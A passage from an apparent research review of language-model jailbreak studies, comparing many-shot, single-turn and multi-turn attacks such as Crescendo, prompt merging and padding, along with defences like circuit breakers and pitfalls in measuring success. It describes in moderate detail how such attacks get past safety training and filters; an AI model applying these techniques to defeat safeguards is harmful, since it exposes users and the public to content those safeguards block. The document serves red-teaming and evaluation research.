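Wei, Wang and Wang (2023) came much closer in October with *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Their In-Context Attack puts harmful questions and answers before the real request, exactly as many-shot jailbreaking does. On 100 AdvBench behaviours, its success rate against the open model Vicuna-7B was 10% with one example, 12% with two, 18% with three, 31% with four and 44% with five. They tested no more than five examples, although the success rate was still rising steeply.

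A later revision of the paper, which cites work from April 2024, reports results with more shots. Vicuna reached 87% at ten shots and 89% at fifteen, the most that would fit in its 4,096-token window. GPT-4 went from 1% at five shots to 81% at twenty. If the first version used a Vicuna model with the same window, Wei and colleagues could have fit three times as many examples as they tried in October 2023.

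They did find space limiting, though. In the first version, they cut each sample answer to a single agreeable sentence to fit in more examples. The model then agreed in one sentence and stopped, which they counted as a failure. For future work, they suggested choosing better examples but did not mention using a larger model to fit more in.

The success rates in the revision are hard to reconcile with those for Claude 2.0, on which eight or sixteen examples had little effect. The two groups used different models, requests and judges, so the results may not conflict. But the revision suggests that a small context window protected other models less than the low success rates on Claude 2.0 imply.

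### Window size, price or habit?

For a hard target like Claude 2.0, context window size explains why nobody had found this attack in early 2023, but it stops being a good explanation around the middle of that year.

After that, price could have discouraged a large experiment, but it is unlikely to have discouraged a first try with one long prompt. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) estimates that test prompts in HarmBench are about 100 tokens long, so one 205-shot prompt uses as much input as 700 of them. But researchers were already using a lot of computing on other attacks. Wei and colleagues needed about 30 minutes of computing to optimise each GCG prompt, compared with five seconds for a prompt with examples. The comparison with long prompts isn't entirely fair, because GCG ran on the researchers' own hardware, while long windows were mostly found in commercial models that charge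 by the token.

Habit probably accounts for some of the remaining months. Wei and colleagues observed in 2023 that existing attacks were "only conducted on a new conversation without context". Researchers were taking short requests from a fixed list and looking for better wording. The interface between tool and target would have accepted a many-shot jailbreak, but neither GCG's search for suffixes nor PAIR's rewording would plausibly have led to a script of 200 exchanges.

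There may be little delay left to explain. The paper's reference list gives 28 January 2024 as the date OpenAI's model documentation was consulted, so the work was under way by then, about six months after Claude 2 became available. The experiments must have taken some of that time, and Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing. In its post, Anthropic expected that the attack would soon be discovered by others, "if it hasn't been already", because long context windows were getting so much attention. Six months or less is a normal interval between a new feature and a paper about its weaknesses.

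The single-turn interface explains essentially none of the delay in this case, and limited capacity explains most of it for Claude 2.0. For the short version of the attack, the delay looks more like habit. Ten examples would have fitted into the context windows of early 2023 and might well have broken a weaker model, but the first measurements came in October and stopped at five examples.

### Defences and later models

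Limiting the context window would stop the attack, but users would lose the benefits of a long window. Anil and colleagues tried training instead. Ordinary safety training raised the starting point of the curve without reducing `α`, so the attack needed more shots but still worked eventually. Training on many-shot attacks of up to ten shots had the same result in tests with up to 30.

Changing the prompt worked better. The researchers warned the model, before and after the incoming text, that it might be facing a trick. This cut the success rate of 205-shot prompts from 61% to 2%, whereas adding 20 examples of refusals only cut it to 54%. They left open how much the warnings would interfere with legitimate requests.

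Ackerman and Panickssery, one of whom also worked on the original paper, later got better results from training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal. They also had the software remove the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so the attacker had to use imitations of them. With both changes, adding shots no longer made harmful answers more likely on three of their four datasets. Their training attacks had up to 65 shots, which may be why they succeeded where the ten-shot training had not.

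On the fourth dataset, the attack still grew stronger with length. They estimated that it would start working again at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, and found this reassuring because they thought the model's context window was 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran models from the same Llama 3.1 family with up to 128K tokens. If the estimate is right, the attack would work on the trained model well within its real context window.

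Newer experiments also cast doubt on the smooth curve. Kim and colleagues tested open Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful requests and found that context length mattered more than the number of shots. Success often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. *PANDAS* (2025), which introduces an improved version of the attack, reports success rates above 60% at 64 shots on Llama-3.1-8B, but finds that more shots do not always help.

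The content of the examples mattered little in Kim and colleagues' experiments. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless filler text. However, these prompts also opened with an instruction to play a secret role. When that instruction was safe, the prompts mostly failed until the context was nearly full. The filler was therefore making the role-play attack more effective, so in-context learning from harmful examples doesn't fully explain the results.

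If padding is enough, long attacks are much easier to test than the original paper implied, because a tester can add harmless text to requests from an existing dataset. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* does this and compares the cost with that of simply retrying a short prompt:

`N = B / (P + L)`

`N` is the number of attempts that a budget of `B` tokens allows, `P` is the length of the request, set at 100 tokens, and `L` is the length of the harmless text. A budget of 10,000 tokens allows 100 attempts without padding, or ten with 900 tokens of padding each. In the paper's experiments, some padding always gave a better chance of success than using the same budget for short prompts alone, and the advantage grew with the budget. The calculation leaves out the work of writing the harmless text, which an attacker can reuse.

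These four follow-up studies date from 2025, so they cannot show how the leading models of 2026 handle very long prompts. Kim and colleagues also left out most commercial models, because built-in filters would have made it hard to tell what the model itself was doing. A company's filters might catch a 70,000-token script that the model alone would have followed.

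## How much do single-turn tests miss?

Estimates of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks run from about 3 percentage points to more than 70, and on a few models single prompts succeed more often than conversations. Some of this range reflects real differences between models. The rest arises because researchers who gave the attacker more turns often also changed who was attacking, how many tries the attacker had, or how a judge scored the replies.

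### People against automated attacks

The best-known measurement comes from Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for clients. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Nathaniel Li, Ziwen Han and colleagues tested four defences that had looked strong against automated attacks. Each defence protected a version of Llama 3 8B. The researchers used 240 of HarmBench's behaviours, leaving out those about copyright.

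The human testers worked in an ordinary chat window and had up to 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked each apparent success, and if they rejected it, a third tester tried. GPT-4o then checked what the reviewers had approved. Most of the testers had already red-teamed at least three leading models before release.

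The six automated attacks, which included GCG and PAIR, were all single-turn. Li and colleagues also calculated a combined score, which counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Best automated attack | All six combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
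| LAT | trains the model while disturbing its internal activity | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | commercial model that also uses circuit breaking | 0% (developers' figure) | not tested | 70.4% |

On the first three defences, people beat the combined attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 points. The CYGNET figures are not comparable because its developers may have tested the model with different instructions.

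How much a single-turn test would have missed depends on the defence. Against DERTA, the six attacks together broke two-thirds of the behaviours, enough to show that it was weak, although no single attack broke more than 35%. The same tests on circuit breakers or LAT would have made the model look safe about nine times out of ten.

The experiment changed both the attacker and the number of turns, so it can't show how much each contributed. The testers had other advantages too, since they could choose among three temperature settings, which control how random the replies are, and up to three people might try the same behaviour. But two of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the testers never saw. Li and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as a one-to-one comparison.

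They also report that 91.62% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. Nobody limited the length of a conversation, so this figure doesn't show how many of those attacks needed the extra turns. People broke about 71% of behaviours on average across the four defences, so they broke about 6% with a single message, which is less than the combined automated attacks achieved on any of the first three defences. That 6% is a minimum for what people could do in one message, because testers who knew they had only one would have put more work into it. The researchers suggest limiting testers to one message as a future experiment.

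Some of the testers' advantage came from remembering earlier conversations, which a single-turn tool could imitate. One tester working against the circuit breakers defence asked simple questions to learn which words triggered it, then opened a new conversation and avoided them. PAIR's attacker has the same kind of memory.

An automated multi-turn attack would have helped separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of human attackers. Li and colleagues describe one such attack, Crescendo, as closely related to their own setup, but they left it out because nobody had released code for it. They took the settings for all six attacks they did run from HarmBench. This is direct evidence that the available tools shape what researchers measure, even when they know about an attack the tools lack. The obstacle was the effort of reimplementing Crescendo, not secrecy, since PyRIT's developers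 wrote their own version that same year.

The team found a similar pattern with a model trained to forget hazardous biology. On 43 questions, people beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 points, and 85.7% of their successes took more than one turn. They had no time limit per question on this task and spent 240 hours on it in total.

The researchers published most of the successful conversations as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations, about five per conversation. They removed the models' replies for safety. Other researchers can send the prompts to new models, although the testers wrote them in response to older models' replies.

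### The same words in two formats

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, controlled for the attacker's skill. They wrote each attack once and sent it in two formats, as a single prompt and as a series of pieces in the same conversation.

The attacks use a word-substitution code. In the paper's harmless example, "build" stands for "write", "interesting" for "academic" and "birdhouse" for "paper", so "build an interesting birdhouse" means "write an academic paper". In the multi-turn format, each substitution is sent in its own message, and the coded request comes last.

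The researchers tested this on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and labelled 382 cases by hand, each covering both formats. On average, the attack succeeded 21.0% of the time as one prompt and 24.1% as a conversation.

The difference of 3.1 points is small, but the two formats did not always succeed with the same prompts. Of the prompts that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. The remaining 50% worked both ways. The smallest number of successful prompts that fits these percentages is 12:

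| | Worked as a conversation | Failed as a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Worked as one prompt** | 6 | 1 |
| **Failed as one prompt** | 5 | not counted |

With these counts, a single-turn test would have found 7 of the 12 working attacks (58.3%) and missed 5, while a multi-turn test would have missed 1.

The true number of successes could be 24 or more, but it can't be very large, because 382 cases spread over eight models is only about 48 per model. With 12 successes, the evidence for a difference would be five prompts against one. If the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. With 24 successes, the split would be ten against two, and that probability would fall to about 4%.

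Gibbs and colleagues also ran each prompt only once per format, and models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. If a prompt works half the time, two identical runs will give different results half the time. Some of the attacks that seemed to need a conversation would therefore probably have worked in a single turn on a second try.

GPT-3.5 showed the opposite result. Every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as one prompt, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as one prompt. The model often failed to follow the code, understanding 25.0% of the single prompts and 16.7% of the conversations. A weak model can therefore look safe in a multi-turn test because it cannot follow the conversation. Across all eight models, counting only cases in which the model understood the request, attacks succeeded in 28.7% of single prompts and 36.1% of conversations.

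Single prompts also did better against one filter the researchers tested, which was built on GPT-4. It stopped every conversation but let through 14.1% of the single prompts. This may be because a conversation gave the filter several messages to flag, and flagging one was enough to block the attack.

The messages in these attacks are fixed in advance, so the target's replies cannot change them. The 3.1 points therefore measure only the effect of splitting a text into several messages, not what an attacker gains by adapting to the replies. Adapting to replies is the main idea of Crescendo, and Gibbs and colleagues avoided it because such an attack has no natural single-turn version to compare it with.

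### Crescendo against circuit breakers

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used PyRIT to run Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, against Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals per model, allowing up to ten turns and ten backtracks per attempt.

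Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the ordinary model and 54.2% on the one protected by circuit breakers, so the defence prevented about one success in six. The paper that introduced circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of only 3.8% for single-turn attacks that the model had not seen in training. The 54.2% and 3.8% figures come from tests with different goals and judges, so the 50-point difference is only a rough estimate of what single-turn tests missed.

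Still, the result helps separate the effect of conversation from that of human ingenuity in the Scale AI experiment. Against the same defence, human testers succeeded on 51.7% of behaviours and PAIR on 5.4%. Crescendo is automated and adaptive, like PAIR, but its target remembers the conversation, and its success rate is close to the human testers' rate. This suggests that conversation mattered more than human ingenuity, although Crescendo also had more chances to succeed than PAIR did.

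The 54.2% depends on PyRIT's scoring models, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found did not always agree with their own definition of a successful jailbreak. They therefore manually carried out the five attacks they studied in detail. Some attempts also seem to be missing from the count, because most of the percentages for individual goals, such as 7.1% and 94.4%, do not correspond to a whole number out of 20.

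The detailed study suggests why the defence failed. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise harmful content from the model's internal activity while it processes a reply. On new single-turn examples, the classifier was right 99.9% of the time for the protected model. They then tried it on the final, harmful replies from the five Crescendo conversations. As the model saw more of the earlier turns, the classifier marked less of the same reply as harmful, usually with a sharp drop after one extra turn.

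A developer who tested this classifier only on single prompts would have thought it nearly perfect. The researchers acknowledge that it may be detecting some difference between the two kinds of text other than harm, but it would fail as a safeguard either way.

### Tests of newer models

The largest comparisons come from Cisco, which sells the testing platform that its researchers used. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. On average, single-turn attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time and multi-turn attacks 64.21%. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows results for all eight open models and three of the closed ones.

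| Model | Report | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | November 2025 | 12.70% | 86.18% | +73 |
| Mistral Large 2 | November 2025 | 21.97% | 92.78% | +71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2025 | 16.70% | 87.02% | +70 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | November 2025 | 18.07% | 79.65% | +62 |
| Phi-4 | November 2025 | 6.35% | 54.20% | +48 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | November 2025 | 7.42% | 48.36% | +41 |
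| GPT-OSS-20b | November 2025 | 6.35% | 39.66% | +33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | November 2025 | 15.33% | 25.86% | +11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May 2026 | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55 |
| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2026 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +9 |

In the 2025 report, Chang and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks as 2 to 10 times as successful as single-turn ones, but their table gives a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times, which is still large.

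Gemma 3 1B ranked fifth of the eight open models on single-turn tests, yet it did best against multi-turn attacks. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on safety. A simpler explanation may be that the model, which has only about a billion parameters, has trouble following a long attack, just as GPT-3.5 had trouble following the coded prompts.

Success depended much more on the model than on the multi-turn strategy. On Mistral Large 2, the five strategies in the 2025 report succeeded between 89% and 95% of the time, with Crescendo in the middle. On Gemma, they ranged from 20% to 33%. A tester could have found the weakness in Mistral's model without knowing about Crescendo, by using any of the other four strategies. If earlier models were similar, a tool with even a basic multi-turn mode might have been enough to show that they were vulnerable.

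The direction of the gap varied more among the closed models. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, and the attack success rate on Nova Lite was 34.74 points lower in conversation. Single-turn and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 points on eight of the 15 models. When xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast ran in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, its multi-turn attack success rate was 44.83 points lower than with the mode off.

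It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the models. The 6,986 multi-turn attacks took place in only 1,456 conversations, nearly five in each, so they were not independent. Gibbs and colleagues sent the same content in both formats, but Conley and Chang don't describe doing so. The Nova results could mean that Amazon's models are unusually good at following a long conversation, or that the single prompts happened to include tricks that work well on them. The tests also left out the filters and instructions that companies add to finished products.

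A smaller test from August 2026 shows that a perfect single-turn score can be misleading. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, four open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, resisted every single-turn attack without any added defence. When the researchers split the attacks over several turns, with a monitor watching the conversation, success rates ranged from 5.0% against OLMo-3.1 to 75.7% against DeepSeek-R1, which had resisted all 100 single-turn attacks.

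*Breaking the Assumptions* attributes the risk to safety training that focuses on refusing single prompts. Li and colleagues had suggested much the same in 2024. If they are right, developers who trained models to pass single-turn tests may have helped create a gap that those tests then failed to reveal. Neither team tested this by training one model on single prompts and another on conversations.

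### When the comparison is unfair

Some recent results sound more dramatic than their experiments justify. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe an automated attacker that works through five phases, from learning what the target can do to extracting the forbidden content. They tried it on six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, with seven harmful goals each, and ran all 42 attacks three times. The attack succeeded 97.6% to 100% of the time when a reply needed only one of three kinds of harmful detail to count as a success, and 66.7% to 78.6% of the time when it needed all three.

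Shen and colleagues also stopped the attack early. On the lenient measure, it succeeded 28.6% of the time if it ended after the second phase, 35.7% after the third and 97.6% after the fourth. The early phases mostly explore what the target will refuse, so ending the attack there removes the main attempt as well as the extra turns, and the increase cannot be attributed to conversation length alone. The attacker also received scores from the judge during the attack, which a real attacker would not. Because the experiment did not include a single-turn attack for comparison, it shows that these models were vulnerable in 2026 but not how much a single-turn test would have missed.

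*MultiBreak*, the May 2026 benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks, compares six-turn attacks with single prompts in the five categories of harm where single prompts had succeeded least. The six-turn attacks raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. But categories chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when measured again. *MultiBreak* also kept only the multi-turn attacks that worked on most of the models used to build it, while the single prompts came from another program.

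A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids that filter. The researchers took 50 new single-turn requests and had their attack generator turn them into conversations:

| Target | Original prompt | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations of two to six turns raised success by 3 to 13 points, much less than the headline figure. Longer conversations helped on two of the models but did worse than shorter ones on Llama. The generator wrote the messages in advance, as in the experiment by Gibbs and colleagues, so it could not react to replies. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn success was small in both of these fixed-script studies but large for Crescendo, an adaptive attack.

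A stronger single-turn attack can also eliminate the gap. *SRTJ* (2026) presents a single-turn method that beat the best multi-turn attack in its comparison by 7% to 20%, in relative terms, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The multi-turn attack won on Llama 3 8B. These are old models, and a different multi-turn attack might have done better, but the result shows that any measured gap depends on which two attacks are compared. Zhang and colleagues point out that a multi-turn method may score higher because its prompts are better or because it gets more tries.

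An average can also make one successful technique look like a general advantage of multi-turn attacks. *APort Vault* (2026) tests agents that make payments, and an attack succeeds only if the agent sends money it shouldn't. At the middle difficulty levels, with no safeguard besides the model itself, single-turn attacks succeeded 10 times in 36,637 attempts across six categories. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 130 times in 34,913 attempts, a rate about 14 times as high. But 112 of those 130 successes came from one category, in which the attacker used forged receipts. Without that category, single-turn attacks succeeded 9 times and multi-turn attacks 18 times, so multi-turn attacks were only about twice as effective.

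*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, avoids comparing published success rates for multi-turn attacks because studies differ in their turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that researchers report their turn limit, whether they reset the conversation between trials, and whether success requires one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

### Has the gap narrowed?

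The best evidence of improvement comes from reusing old attacks. *MultiBreak* sent the human-written MHJ prompts from 2024 to newer models and scored the replies with two automated judges, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

| Attacks | Target | Llama Guard | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | GPT-4.1-mini | 40.2% | 70.1% |
| MHJ | GPT-5 | 8.7% | 42.2% |
| New attacks from the *MultiBreak* team | GPT-5 | 32.4% | 54.9% |

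By either judge's scores, GPT-5 resisted the old human attacks much better than GPT-4.1-mini did. New attacks succeeded against GPT-5 more often than the old ones, though less often than the old ones had against GPT-4.1-mini, so some of the improvement may apply only to older attacks. GPT-4.1-mini is also a smaller model, which may account for some of the difference.

The differences between judges are larger than many of the gaps researchers are trying to measure. On another set of multi-turn attacks against GPT-5, the success rate was 0.6% according to Llama Guard and 51.9% according to GPT-4o-mini. A check against human labels does not settle which judge to trust, because the GPT judge's agreement with people varied widely by model. It matched human labels on 91.3% of replies from GPT-4.1-mini but only 13.4% of those from the small DeepSeek model, where Llama Guard matched them 77.2% of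 the time. The check did not include GPT-5.

If multi-turn success rates fell, the gap between them and single-turn rates would not necessarily shrink, since single-turn rates may have fallen too. Measuring a trend in the gap would require running the same single-turn and multi-turn tests on successive generations of a model. Cisco's two reports don't do this. The first covers open models and the second covers closed ones, and they use different numbers of prompts.

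The gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates remained in 2026. In Cisco's May tests, about 1 in 36 single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with 1 in 4 multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of only 9 percentage points, but multi-turn attacks still succeeded five times as often as single prompts. Gemini 3 Pro's gap of 55 points was larger than the average for the open models tested six months earlier.

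## If a conversation can be rewritten as one prompt, was the tool the obstacle?

Multi-turn attacks could outperform single prompts for reasons other than the turns themselves. A critic of the idea that single-turn tools delayed discoveries might argue that an attack's success depends instead on its content, such as its framing and the order in which it raises ideas, and on how many tries the attacker gets. Conversations tend to have better content because skilled people or strong models write them. They also tend to include more tries because a judge often checks every reply. If the critic is right, a single-turn tool with equally good content and as many tries should do as well, which would mean the one-prompt interface didn't keep anyone from finding vulnerabilities.

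### Merging a conversation into one prompt

The best evidence for the critic comes from Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*. For each of the 537 conversations in Scale AI's MHJ dataset, they combined the tester's messages, in order and without the model's replies, into a single prompt. They used three fixed formats (a bulleted list, a numbered list and something resembling a short computer program), so nobody reworded the attacks. They call the method M2S, for multi-turn to single-turn.

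For the shop assistant, the prompt would list the three friendly questions and ask for answers in order. The assistant writes its reply from start to finish, so by the third question it has already written its own answer about a fair gesture, and "that gesture" has something to refer to. A single reply can therefore reproduce part of what happens in a conversation.

| Target | Original conversation | Bulleted | Numbered | Program-like | Best of the three |
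|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

In the paper's headline result, single prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations. Those figures count a success if any of three formats worked, while the original conversation got one chance. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case, since a real attacker may not be able to try every format. Individually, the formats beat the original in 6 of 12 comparisons, once by only 0.1 points, and the average gain across all 12 was under 2 points.

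Replaying the original conversation three times would also have raised its score. On GPT-4o, the best of three replays would have scored between 71.5% and 97.7%, depending on how much the outcome varies between replays. The rewrites' 89.0% is inside that range, so the extra attempts alone might explain the gain.

The judging also favoured the rewrites. The judge scored only the last reply in a conversation, but the reply to a merged prompt answers all the messages. Harmful answers to earlier messages could therefore count only in the merged version.

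Single prompts still did about as well as replayed conversations, even though the MHJ conversations had been selected because they worked as conversations. On two other collections of multi-turn attacks, individual single-prompt formats beat the original conversations in 9 of 12 comparisons on one and 7 of 12 on the other. The critic is right that much of an attack's content survives the conversion.

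Ha and colleagues suggest that some tactics still need a multi-turn exchange, such as telling the model to continue from its own refusal. Their counts are too small to establish this. When the 18 attacks that used this tactic were each merged into one prompt, one went from a high score to zero, and two went from zero to a high score.

### Who found the conversations?

M2S shows that these attacks can be written as a single prompt. People had already found every one of them by chatting, and the conversion added only formatting, so the result does not show that people could have found them with a single-turn tool.

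A follow-up, *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (2025), automates the search for better formats with a program that proposes templates, tests them on a target and improves them over five generations. But each template still needs a finished conversation to fill it. Neither study produced one of these prompts from only a forbidden request and a single-turn tool.

Single-turn tools had already had a chance to find similar prompts. In Scale AI's tests of the circuit breakers defence, six automated single-turn attacks together elicited far fewer behaviours than people did. Ha and colleagues did not try their merged prompts on that defence. If those prompts work there, effective single prompts existed for many behaviours that the tools failed to elicit, and the problem was how the tools searched.

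The interface can still affect the search, because it determines what feedback the attacker gets. Suppose a tester is writing the three friendly questions without knowing which ones will work. In a conversation, the assistant answers the first two and refuses the third, so the tester knows which one to change. If the tester sends all three as a list and gets a single refusal, any of them could have caused it. An attack that fits in one prompt may therefore be easier to develop in a conversation. This is plausible, but M2S doesn't test it.

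### How retries raise a success rate

The critic's other point is about the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability `p`, and the tries are independent, then

`P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K`

If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each try, it fails ten times in a row with probability `0.9^10`, or about 35%. An attacker who tries ten times therefore succeeds at least once about 65% of the time, even though the attack itself is no better.

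Published comparisons often mix up how well a method works with how many tries it gets. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for its rival, GCG. The first method drew 392 replies for each request, while GCG drew one. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

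Multi-turn attacks can also appear more effective than single-turn ones because they get more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025), which presents an automated multi-turn attacker, reports 86% success over five turns and 35% for single-turn attempts, and attributes the difference to the adaptive exchange. But if five independent single-turn attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time.

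The formula usually overstates how much retries help, because some requests are harder than others. If one request in ten always works and the rest never do, the average success rate stays at 10% however often the attacker tries. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single-turn attacker called Jailbreak-R1 succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 19.6% of the time with one attempt. The formula predicts 89% for ten attempts, but the measured rate was 70.5%.

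Some retries only repeat an earlier attempt. Resending the same prompt under HarmBench's fixed settings, for example, gains nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a set of stored responses that turned out to be one attempt copied many times, and recommends checking how many are distinct.

When replies do vary, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2 7B without disguising them. With one reply per request, a judge based on the Qwen3 model found no successes. With 100 replies per request, it found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of 160 undisguised requests at a very random setting and got a success rate of 83% on the same model, though many of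 the requests were not actually harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88%, but with a different judge.

Retries also multiply the judge's mistakes. In the experiment with 100 replies, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases reported 100% success, because every request got at least one reply without such a phrase. A judge that wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes has about an 87% chance of making that mistake at least once in 100 harmless replies. Attacks that stop at the first apparent success are especially prone to these false successes. When Feng and colleagues had the same judge score one such attack's outputs again, it no longer counted 15.1% of the original successes.

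The number of tries can change which of two attacks looks better. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed story template with a method that repeatedly rewords the request. The rewording method scored 64% to the template's 32% when it could draw up to 25 replies and the template only one. With up to five replies each, the template scored 66% and the rewording method 16%. But the rewording method also had only one starting point in the second comparison, down from five, so the number of replies may not account for the whole reversal.

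### Five multi-turn attacks on equal terms

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of control to conversations. They ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours and used the same model to write the attacks. At first, each attack used roughly its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to five turns, ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed.

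| Attack | GPT-4o, own settings | GPT-4o, limited budget | GPT-4o, limited budget and three judges | GPT-5, own settings | GPT-5, limited budget and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
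| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first on GPT-4o and from last to second on GPT-5. The other attacks did worse for different reasons. ActorBreaker normally tries a new angle when one fails, so it lost 34 points on GPT-4o when limited to one. Foot-in-the-Door lost little from the smaller budget, but its own judge was lenient. Even with the full budget, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree.

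Zhang and colleagues then replaced one component of Crescendo at a time with the equivalent from another attack. The component that writes the messages mattered most, and any replacement for it substantially reduced success. Replacing the components that repair a refused message and decide when to retry had more moderate effects.

The content of the messages mattered more than the machinery around them, which seems to support the critic, but having a conversation may have helped produce the better content. Crescendo and XTeaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, write each message after reading the target's replies, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why those two did better.

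They also tested whether an attacker needs a large collection of strategies. XTeaming invents a set of strategies, each with its own persona and plan, and uses a different one in each run. Crescendo has one fixed strategy, but the model that writes its messages chooses words with some randomness, so no two runs are quite alike. Over 15 runs, Crescendo's message writer reached a high success rate within the first few, while XTeaming's improved gradually to about the same level.

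Repeated sampling can rival the more elaborate method because conversations diverge even without planning. A small change in the opening message leads to a different reply, which shapes the next message. Much of XTeaming's planned variety also disappeared as the conversations went on. Its opening messages varied more between runs than Crescendo's, but the two methods' full conversations were almost equally varied.

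A tool could therefore be fairly effective with one good conversational strategy and many retries, if somebody supplies the strategy. But all five attacks are multi-turn, so the comparison can't show whether single prompts would have done as well with the same budget.

### Does the attacker need to read the replies?

Feng and colleagues trained an attacker that writes all its messages, up to seven, before the target receives the first one. The target can see the earlier turns, but its replies don't affect the later messages, so the attack, called SEMA, is multi-turn but not adaptive.

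SEMA succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across three models, compared with 55.1% for the best single-turn method and 40.9% for Crescendo. Each method was tested on the same number of HarmBench behaviours, with one attempt per behaviour. A judge scored only the final reply, so extra turns did not give SEMA extra chances to succeed.

This does not show that planning ahead beats adapting, because Crescendo could not adapt to the models it was tested on. To treat all the methods alike, Feng and colleagues ran it against GPT-4.1-mini, then replayed its messages to the models under test. Crescendo scored 45.9% on GPT-4o this way, but 67.3% in the strictest test in *MT-JailBench*, where the conversations were live. The attacker models and judges also differed, so replaying may explain only part of the gap.

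SEMA had also learned from replies before the test began. During training, the attacker generated about 35,000 conversation plans and received a score based on Llama 3.1 8B's final reply to each. What it learned depended on how those replies were scored. When the researchers rewarded any final reply without a refusal phrase, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions, which nobody refuses, and its success rate under a stricter judge was zero. An attacker can therefore do without feedback during the conversation if it received plenty in training.

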